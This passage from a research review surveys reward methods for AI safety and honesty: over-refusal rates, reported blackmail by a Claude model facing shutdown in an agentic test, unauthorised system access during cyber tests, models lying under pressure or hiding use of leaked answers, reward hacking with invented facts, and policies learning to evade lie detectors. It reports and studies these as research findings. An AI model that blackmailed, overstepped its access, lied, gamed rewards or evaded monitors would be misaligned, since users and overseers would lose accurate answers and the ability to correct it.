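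If the weight w on criticising the user is −2, an answer that almost certainly does so (φ = 0.9) loses 1.8. The researchers fit the weights on synthetic answers so that the total reward ranks an ideal answer above a flawed refusal, and a flawed refusal above an answer with forbidden content. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the judge's prompts.

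The team compared three versions of a large model, each with a different reward. The first two columns of results come from human evaluation.

| Reward | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 75.9% | 38.5% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 75.6% | 39.8% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 74.4% | 38.8% |

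Training with the rules made the model safer than training on helpfulness alone, without a clear change in general ability. The 1.5-point fall on MMLU could be chance, since the standard errors are 0.8 and 0.9. Compared with a model trained on human ratings, the rule-based model refused far fewer harmless requests but was slightly less safe. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, which hides the fact that the advantage over human ratings is entirely in usefulness.

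In later methods, the model being trained applies the written rules itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, credit Deliberative Alignment, a 2024 method, with showing that a model resists jailbreaks better and makes fewer needless refusals when it reasons about a written policy before answering. In their method, the model also writes the policy from a few labelled examples and revises it after mistakes. On one set of jailbreaks, this raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers from 6.7% to 93.3%, and the model still answered every harmless prompt. The smaller Qwen3-4B did better with a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies, so the approach seems to need a reasonably capable model.

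### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the reasoning as well as the answer. An LLM judge gives separate rewards for assessing the risk explicitly, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful safe advice. The team calls these rewards verifiable, although they depend on a language model's judgement rather than an exact check.

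The method is also meant to avoid the safety tax, which Sun and colleagues define as

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\left(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\right),$$

where J_r is performance on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ the model before safety training and θ the model afterwards. They train on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks alongside the harmful prompts. At each step they calculate two gradients, one for the change in parameters that would help safety and one for the change that would help reasoning. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning:

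$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2} \, g_r.$$

In a model with only two parameters, suppose the safety update is (2, −1) and the reasoning update is (0, 1). The safety update would undo progress on reasoning, so the formula changes it to (2, 0).

The table compares scores before and after training. The safety score averages eight measures, and the general ability score averages two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU. The last column shows scores for reinforcement learning with a single safe-or-unsafe reward.

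| Size of DeepSeek-R1 model | Safety before | Safety after | General before | General after | General after single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 72.5 |

(Sun and colleagues print 65.8 for the 14-billion model's original safety, but the eight scores average 60.8.)

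Training with the single reward lowered general ability by 0.9 to 3.7 points, and SAVeR² avoided most or all of that loss. The slight gains at two model sizes are weak evidence of spillover from the harm rewards, since the same runs also rewarded correct mathematics and code. The averages also hide some losses, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. When the team trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its rate of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8% and its safe-reasoning score rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they write that they eliminated the safety tax, though it was small.

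A larger drawback is over-refusal. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and after SAVeR² training it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training mix reduced this to 22.3% but lowered safety by about 3 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without these examples. A developer would probably not release a model that refuses almost half of such prompts, so the version trained with harmless examples is the more realistic guide to what the method can do.

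Safety methods do not necessarily weaken a model's other abilities, and Chen and colleagues avoided a clear loss in their work on ten alignment failures. But the size of the loss depends on which abilities a team tests, and mathematics scores can hold steady while coding or willingness to help declines.

### Safer answers without better safety judgement

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three reasoning models that learned to refuse harmful requests also learned to recognise harmful answers. They collected the models' answers to jailbreak prompts, had an outside model label each answer as safe or unsafe, and asked the models to make the same judgement before and after safety training. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and runs here from 0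 to 100.

The gap is clearest in the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. STAR-1 trains a model to imitate safe answers, GRPO is reinforcement learning with a safety reward, and SInternal is the team's own method.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Safety judgement (F1) | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.6 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| STAR-1 | 18.4% | 59.3 | 81.8% | 76.7% |
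| GRPO | 6.0% | 64.7 | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| SInternal | 13.6% | 89.0 | 84.4% | 80.0% |

In one of the three models, reinforcement learning cut successful jailbreaks by seven-eighths but made the model worse at judging safety, so that it scored about the same as random guessing (63.8). Judgement improved slightly in the other two, by 6.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, although the 7-billion-parameter model still did worse than chance. Training the models to imitate safe answers made judgement worse in all three. A policy trained to refuse therefore may not also work as a safety verifier.

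In SInternal, researchers sample a model's own answers, have Claude Sonnet 4 write a critique of each, and train the model only to produce such critiques. About 6,000 examples were enough to make the model's answers safer, even though it never practised refusing. On jailbreak prompts, the share of reasoning in which a model checked the safety of its answer rose from 16.0% to 50.4%. The critiques seem to matter more than the verdicts. When the team removed the critiques from the training data, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 6.8% to 22.4% on one test.

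The critique training had little effect on mathematics scores. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 89.2% to 88.4% on MATH and from 80.0% to 83.3% on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gain is a single problem. The 14-billion model went from 88.2% to 89.6% on MATH and did not change on AIME. Reinforcement learning did more harm. After SInternal followed by GRPO, the 8-billion model solved 60.0% of the AIME problems, seven fewer than before any safety training, even though the training mix included 3,000 mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the reasoning scores as competitive, which is fair for most of their models but not for the 8-billion model.

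### Does narrow training generalise?

A refusal reward covers only the situations in its prompts, which have often been simple chats. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training environments for Claude 4 were conversations without tools. In tests where the model acted as an agent with access to company email, it sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates how to correct this behavior.

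The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios, very like those in the test, that tempt a model to misbehave. They kept about 10,000 in which the model resisted and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model Anthropic used for human preferences at the time worked even worse, apparently because that model was also poor at evaluating such situations. When the examples included thoughtful ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

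Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test score but not the results on held-out audits. That fix is narrow, and it also makes the test less useful for finding the remaining problems.

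Most of these experiments used supervised training on examples, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also found that adding descriptions of tools to ordinary harmlessness prompts made training generalise better, even though the tools were useless for the task. Using more varied prompts may therefore help more than scoring harm more accurately on the old ones.

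*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses later incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, but Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice dataset shows that broader effects are possible, but a team has to test for them in situations far from its training data.

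Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This weakens methods such as SAVeR², which can reward safe reasoning only when the model writes it out.

### What carries over to capability

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to write better programs. In the experiments that included general benchmarks, scores mostly stayed level or fell. The few gains were small, and some came from runs that also trained on mathematics or code. Greater general ability is also unlikely to make models refuse harmful requests by itself, since the more capable 2024 chat models tended to be less resistant to human-written jailbreaks. Judged by what it targets, a reward for refusing harmful requests therefore favours safety more clearly than most uses of reward modelling.

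The training methods are less specific to safety. In Safe RLHF, a developer could replace the measure of harm with the cost of running the model, and the same multiplier would train a cheaper assistant. Dai and colleagues suggest extending the method beyond helpfulness and harm. The added spillover to capability is probably modest, because constrained reinforcement learning existed before they applied it to language models. The gradient correction in SAVeR² could preserve any existing skill while a developer trains another, which capability work often requires. Rule-based rewards adapt just as easily to rubrics for general quality. Training a model to check its own answers has already been used to improve capability. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

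Harm rewards also have commercial value, which benchmarks do not measure. A bank or school is more likely to buy a chatbot that doesn't produce dangerous or offensive answers, and one that refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process will annoy any customer. Extra sales can pay for more capable models. No published estimate of this effect seems to exist, but companies clearly think the work is worth paying for. OpenAI designed rule-based rewards for a chatbot in production, and the SAVeR² team, which includes staff of Alibaba and a consumer-finance company, used 1,024 AI chips for its largest run.

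Someone could also misuse a harm score by reversing it to train a model to be more harmful, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

Commercial interest makes some projects much easier to fund than others. Companies have a strong reason to reduce refusals of harmless requests, because customers notice them. They have less reason to pay for audits of rare situations far from their training data, where customers may never notice a failure. Datasets and tests for those situations also contribute little to capability.

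## Rewards for honesty

A model that refuses every dangerous request can still mislead its users on other topics. Rewards for honesty aim to stop a model from asserting things it represents as false. Researchers often call this goal truthfulness, but that term also covers accuracy and calibration, and a reward for one of the three may do little for the other two.

Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks a model to confirm it. The model may represent the capital as Canberra or Sydney, and it may give either answer.

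| What the model represents as true | Its answer | Is the answer true? | Is the answer honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

A model that represents Australia's capital as Canberra but answers "Sydney" to please the user is dishonest, even though its internal representation is accurate. The same answer would be honest but wrong if the model represented Sydney as the capital. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that states 90% confidence in its answers and gets 60% of them right is badly calibrated, even if it never contradicts what it represents as true.

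Rewarding true answers mostly rewards knowledge. For example, a model might believe the right answer to 60 of 100 questions and, under pressure, contradict its beliefs 30% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If those contradictions are all false, it gives 42 true answers. Perfect honesty would raise that to 60, and the other 40 could come only from learning more facts. Without pressure, the model would have little reason to lie, so almost all the possible improvement would be in knowledge. In the pressured case, a reward for matching the model's own beliefs would start at 70 and could reach 100 without the model learning anything.

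### Finding out what a model believes

To reward honesty, a developer has to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition avoids the question of whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. A lie is a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to convince someone that the statement is true.

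Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at San Diego Zoo. The evaluators ask the model about this three times in a neutral way. If its answers agree and aren't numbers, they ask two related questions to check that it answers those consistently too. If any of the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplies the facts, so the evaluators don't need to ask.

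The researchers also give the model a pressure prompt, in which honesty conflicts with another goal. In the mammoth example, the model might play a publicist who has to sell tickets. People wrote these prompts by hand because prompts generated by language models tended to look like tests. The researchers excluded prompts containing phrases like "new evidence suggests", since these could change the model's belief instead of pressuring it to lie.

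An LLM judge then works out which answer to the proposition each reply commits to, if any. A vague reply such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the known facts to measure accuracy. The honesty score is

$$\text{honesty} = 1 - P(\text{lie}).$$

The team labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier answers were true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. This is good evidence that the benchmark detects something like lying, but a reward with the same error rate would mislabel about one answer in seven.

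If the benchmark were used as a reward, a policy could also get a perfect score by dodging every question, much as a policy trained only for harmlessness can refuse every request. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief don't count as lies, and they make up 25–35% of responses on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard. A developer would therefore need to reward evasion less than an honest answer.

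The policy could also change the neutral answer used to measure its belief. If the reward compares that answer with the one the policy gives under pressure, the policy gets as much reward for giving the false answer both times as for giving the true one. Taking the neutral answers from a copy of the policy frozen before training prevents this, but those answers become outdated if the policy learns new facts. Neutral questions can't reveal that a model is consistently hiding what it represents as true, which is one reason to consider lie detectors.

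### Honesty and scale

Larger models are more accurate, but they are not generally more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. No model in their main comparison gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time.

The scoring may account for some of the fall in honesty. An answer under pressure can't be counted as a lie if the model showed no consistent belief on the neutral questions. Larger models answer those questions more consistently, so fewer of their answers are exempt for this reason. The overall pattern was similar, though, when the team excluded the examples without a belief.

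Scale Labs has since scored other models on 500 unpublished examples.

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
| o3-mini (low reasoning effort) | 49.7% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% |

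Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 10 points more honest when it reasoned before answering, but extra reasoning did not make o3-mini more honest. The developer seems to matter more than size or reasoning. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, one researcher's preview of tests on seven newer models, reports that accuracy still rises with compute and that most of the models fit the old trend in honesty. Two are much more honest than expected for their compute, and they are also among the most accurate.

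Anthropic's recent models show that high honesty scores are possible but can fall. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 95.4% on MASK, level with the best earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When instructed by a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identified these claims as false but judged them "low-harm", so more knowledge would not have helped.

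The same models rank differently on other tests of honesty. In Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. In another test, where the solution to a coding task had leaked into the model's working files, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Mythos Preview did so even more often, despite scoring 95.4% on MASK. The samples were small, but they show that a model that resists pressure to state false facts may still not volunteer that it took a shortcut.

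### Rewarding confessions separately

Users often need to know how a model did a task as well as whether its facts are right. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which reviews the work, they rewarded honest confessions separately from task performance, and the trained models seldom failed to report their misbehaviour.

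A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. A policy cheats to pass a programming test and earns a task reward of 1. It then reports whether it cheated, and a grader gives the report 1 if it seems honest and 0 otherwise. The grader catches half of all false denials. If confessing forfeits the task reward, the policy earns a total of 1 for confessing and an average of 1.5 for denying, so training reinforces denial. If the rewards are separate, the policy keeps its task reward when it confesses and earns a total of 2, while denying still earns an average of 1.5, so training reinforces confession.

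The drawback is that the policy keeps its reward for cheating, so a confession reward makes misbehaviour visible without making it less common. If a developer later used the confessions to penalise cheating, training would again reward the policy for hiding it.

Training a model to confess changes the parameters it uses for ordinary work, so the training could in theory weaken the model's other abilities. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest "personality" in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that is switched off while the model does its main task. The adapter then cannot affect the main answer, which rules out both a safety tax and any direct gain in ability. It also means that the main answer becomes no more honest.

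A related method has published quantitative results, although it uses supervised examples and no reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level factual questions, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so they deliberately made the model less accurate on these questions.

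They tested it on much longer tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a secret objective and told it to keep that objective hidden. In one, a travel assistant had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. Training the model to admit it raised the F1 score for detection from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The trained model almost never confessed when it had no secret objective. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

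The trained model completed its secret objectives and avoided detection by a monitor about as often as before training. This suggests that the training did not damage its skill at these tasks, although these tasks are no substitute for general benchmarks. It also means that the model still misbehaved about as often, even though it had become more honest about its misconduct.

The result is encouraging because the training conversations contained no secrets, tools or long tasks. But the improvement depended on how the model was questioned. Asking whether it had done anything harmful worked less well than asking about hidden objectives, and starting with open-ended questions led to more denials and refusals. The secret objective was also in the prompt, where the model could read it, and a goal acquired during training may be harder to report.

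Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about four such habits, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of these confessions may be partly true, since one of the habits is inventing citations, which many language models do. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a control model with no implanted misbehaviour gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and collecting data. The wording of the question largely determined the details of the confession.

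A grader that rewards any plausible admission would encourage false admissions. Researchers should therefore also test a confession reward on models and tasks where there is nothing to confess, and penalize false admissions as much as false denials.

### Sycophancy

In the example of Sydney and Canberra, the model that gives in to the user is sycophantic as well as dishonest. A developer can train against sycophancy without checking the facts, by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and rewarding the model when its answer stays the same. A model that is wrong both times still earns the full reward, so extra knowledge doesn't increase its reward. The more capable chat models in Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* tended to be more sycophantic, so greater capability is no substitute for this training.

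A crude version of this reward would teach the model to be stubborn even when it should change its answer. The training prompts should therefore include cases in which the user is right or offers real evidence. Developers should also check the model's tone. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The company did not attribute either change to a particular reward, and the two may be unrelated, but a reward for disagreeing with users could easily cause both.

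Work by Chen and colleagues remains the best evidence that training can reduce sycophancy without a general loss of ability, but it does not show how much capability spillover occurs.

### Checking claims against sources

A factuality reward comes from a verifier that splits an output into separate claims, checks each one against a trusted source, and scores how many the source supports. If the reward measures only the share of claims that are correct, a policy can score well by writing one safe sentence. Designers therefore also reward detail, which gives the policy an incentive to pad.

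*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write biographies under a reward with three components, including detail and correctness. Without a monitor to discourage cheating, training raised the model's detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered its correctness score from 0.23 to 0.11. The average of the two scores still doubled, from 0.27 to 0.54. The model learned to add exact dates, institutions and award years that sounded plausible but were often false. It also inserted lists of invented examples, each of which counted as a separate claim.

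Those numbers come from a reward that failed, and balancing its components better could improve the result. But even a well-designed factuality reward compares the output with a source, not with the model's beliefs. It treats an invented date and a sincerely mistaken one alike, and a policy can always increase its reward by learning more facts. Most of the benefit is therefore in accuracy, which developers have strong commercial reasons to pursue. The part closest to honesty is teaching a model to leave out details it has no basis for. A project could isolate this effect by counting false claims only on subjects the model had no knowledge of before training, and checking that it still has none afterwards.

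### When a verifier cannot recognise a bluff

Some verifiers can confirm one answer but not its opposite. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to decide whether a short program is correct. One program should return a given term of an arithmetic progression but contains "n − 2" in place of "n − 1". The model can answer "buggy" and give an input that exposes the error, which a test can confirm. For example, the program returns 7 instead of 9 for the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2. But if the model answers "correct", no finite set of tests can prove this in general.

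In the experiment, "correct" always earns a fixed reward b, even for a faulty program, to represent bugs that the tests miss. "Buggy" earns a reward r only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p. Honesty about faulty programs therefore pays better when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One of the code models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning, so the reward for a valid counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, where "I don't know" replaced the bluff. Honesty ended at or below 20% in most runs well below the threshold but in no run above it, although some runs above it moved towards bluffing at first.

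Just below the threshold, some runs recovered because the model got better at the task. On one set of logic puzzles, with the ratio at 0.95, honesty fell and then climbed back to 68–85% in all four runs that used a real verifier. Honesty collapsed in four other runs that rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start. The random reward did not train the model to improve its proofs. Capability spillover therefore helped the honesty reward work here. Training only on verified answers raised the success rate on these puzzles from 77% to 86%.

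A larger reward for the honest answer is not always better. With the ratio at 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. With the ratio at 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. An evaluator who measured honesty only on faulty programs would have missed the drop at 3, because a model that calls every program buggy gets a perfect score on faulty ones.

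A grader that sees only the answer cannot tell whether a model is bluffing or has failed to work out the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov could distinguish the two on the easier logic puzzles by examining the model's hidden states. They trained a simple probe on those states before reinforcement learning, and it could still read the right answer after honesty had collapsed, so the model had learned to give a different answer from the one it represented.

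These were small models on purpose-built tasks, but the same incentive exists wherever one answer earns a reward without being checked. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding verified honesty generously at first, then reducing the reward once the model's success rate has risen. On harder logic puzzles, this schedule kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs at a ratio of 0.92, while runs that used that ratio from the start ended at 47% or less. The generous phase also makes the model more skilled, so a developer who wants only honesty would have to count that gain as spillover.

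### Keeping the gain in honesty

The surest way to keep an honesty reward from becoming a reward for knowledge is to reward honest mistakes. The training set should contain many questions that the model gets wrong, and an answer that matches the model's belief should earn the same reward whether the belief is right or wrong. Customers want right answers, so this will look odd in a product, and a company may be tempted to add a bonus for accuracy. The bonus may well be good for customers, but a team that adds it can no longer attribute the whole result to honesty.

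MASK measures accuracy on neutral questions separately from honesty under pressure, so it is easy to check whether a rise in honesty only reflects greater knowledge. If training raises honesty from 60% to 80% while accuracy stays at 70%, the model has not simply learned more of the facts in the test. Reasoning and coding benchmarks are still necessary, because MASK's accuracy score on its neutral questions covers only a small part of general ability.

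A new reward should also beat simpler alternatives. Ren and colleagues added a two-sentence instruction to be honest and truthful to the system prompt, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. They also tried representation engineering, which trained the models' internal states to resemble those produced by honest prompts. This added 6.6 and 13.1 points, so it beat the instruction only on the larger model. Neither method came close to eliminating lies. If a team reports a 10-point gain from a new honesty reward without testing the instruction, the instruction alone might have produced a similar gain without the expense of training.

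## Detecting deceptive and manipulative outputs

MASK uses neutral questions, whereas a lie detector looks for signs of the lie itself in the text or the model's activations. A developer can use the detector only to flag possible lies, which leaves the policy unchanged, or train the policy on the detector's output, which may make the policy more honest or may teach it to lie in ways the detector misses.

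### How a lie detector works

Most detectors that read activations are probes. To build one, researchers collect answers labelled as honest or deceptive, run the language model on each, and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression, which gives a weight to each number in the activations. The estimated probability that an answer is a lie is

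$$P(\text{lie}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

A lie detector flags an answer as a lie when its score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. A higher threshold lowers both. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector that caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

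Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, a detector that detects 91% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will flag 91 lies and 99 honest answers.

Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the threshold was chosen well. *Did you lie?* found an error in the code that set the threshold for a well-known probe from 2025. Correcting it cut the true positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

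A text-based detector is usually an LLM judge that reads the transcript, sometimes including the chain of thought. It works on models whose activations are unavailable, but it takes more compute than a probe and can use only the text. If two models both deny having a secret goal and only one of them has it, a judge that sees just the denials cannot tell them apart.

### How reliable the detectors are

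*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix unreliable probes with more data, a set of 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, such as a search result. Anyone can check such a lie from the transcript, so the same labels work for any competent model. The team left out deceptive intent and misleading truths to avoid philosophical disputes about what counts as deception.

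The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. Each action was followed by a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no" were compared. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The practical difference was larger. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. However, the text monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, and providers' filters blocked many requests to commercial models.

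Lies a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells because a prompt instructs it to. For *Did you lie?*, Britain's AI Security Institute trained models to have a hidden habit or belief and to deny it. On prompted lies, two kinds of probe and a classifier that used answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.) On the trained lies, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

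Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better on seven of these trained models and one of their own. Their probes had AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, but 81%, 83% and 63% on the others. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simpler method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, slightly above the 90.8% of one of their most elaborate probes, so a new probe should have to beat this method.

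A probe can also fail because its training examples were too narrow. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted truth probes using only examples in which the model was complying with its task. On a model that had learned to deceive because deception earned reward, these probes had an AUROC close to zero, so they ranked nearly every pair of true and false examples the wrong way round. Probes fitted on both compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000, which shows that the activations still contained the truth.

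### What a detector adds to capability

A detector that only flags outputs has almost no direct effect on a model's general ability. It reads the model's outputs or activations without changing its parameters, so the model's math and coding scores stay the same. A developer could use the detector to choose among several answers, but its score would only help in choosing an honest one.

Using a probe's score as a reward is less specific to safety. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a capability paper, uses a probe to estimate how useful a new practice task would be for training, and rewards a task-writing model for tasks with high scores. It runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model for stability, a precaution that safety researchers also take.

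Probes also appeal to capability developers because they are cheap. *Features as Rewards* reports spending about $3,818 to compute probe rewards for 300 training steps, and estimates that an LLM judge with web search would have cost $344,064.

Making a detector's output part of the reward can change a model's general ability, because training changes the policy's parameters. In *Features as Rewards*, general ability changed little. MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and the other benchmarks moved by a point or less in either direction. The safety gain from training was also modest, with the trained policy alone hallucinating 10% less. Most of the paper's headline 58% reduction in hallucinations came from a monitoring system that corrected the model as it wrote.

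### Training a policy with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave ran the most direct test of whether such training makes a model honest or evasive. They imagined a company whose cheap labellers prefer pleasing lies, without noticing that they are false, and whose expensive labellers recognise every lie. A detector screens the answers and sends suspicious ones to the expensive labellers. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1.

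The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that everything has worked normally. The researchers used 5% of the examples to build the detector, 5% to test the trained policies, and the other 90% for training.

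They turned the rewards into simulated choices between the two answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. An undetected lie has a reward 1 higher than the truth, so the labeller picks it 73% of the time. A detected lie has a reward 2 lower, and the formula gives

$$P(\text{detected lie} \succ \text{truth}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{1}} \approx 0.12.$$

The paper gives this figure as 5%, which would require a gap of about 3. That is the gap between an undetected and a detected lie, so Cundy and Gleave may have compared the wrong pair. The error doesn't change the measured results, but it affects a comparison in the paper, because a policy that merely copied the labellers' choices would lie 12% of the time with a perfect detector, rather than 5%.

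The experiment compared two training algorithms, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. In GRPO, a version of the usual training loop, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy learns directly from the existing pairs and writes no answers during training. The table shows three of the resulting policies.

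| Algorithm | Lies detected during labelling | Average reward for a lie | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The average reward follows from the detection rate t. A lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 otherwise, so its average is

$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t.$$

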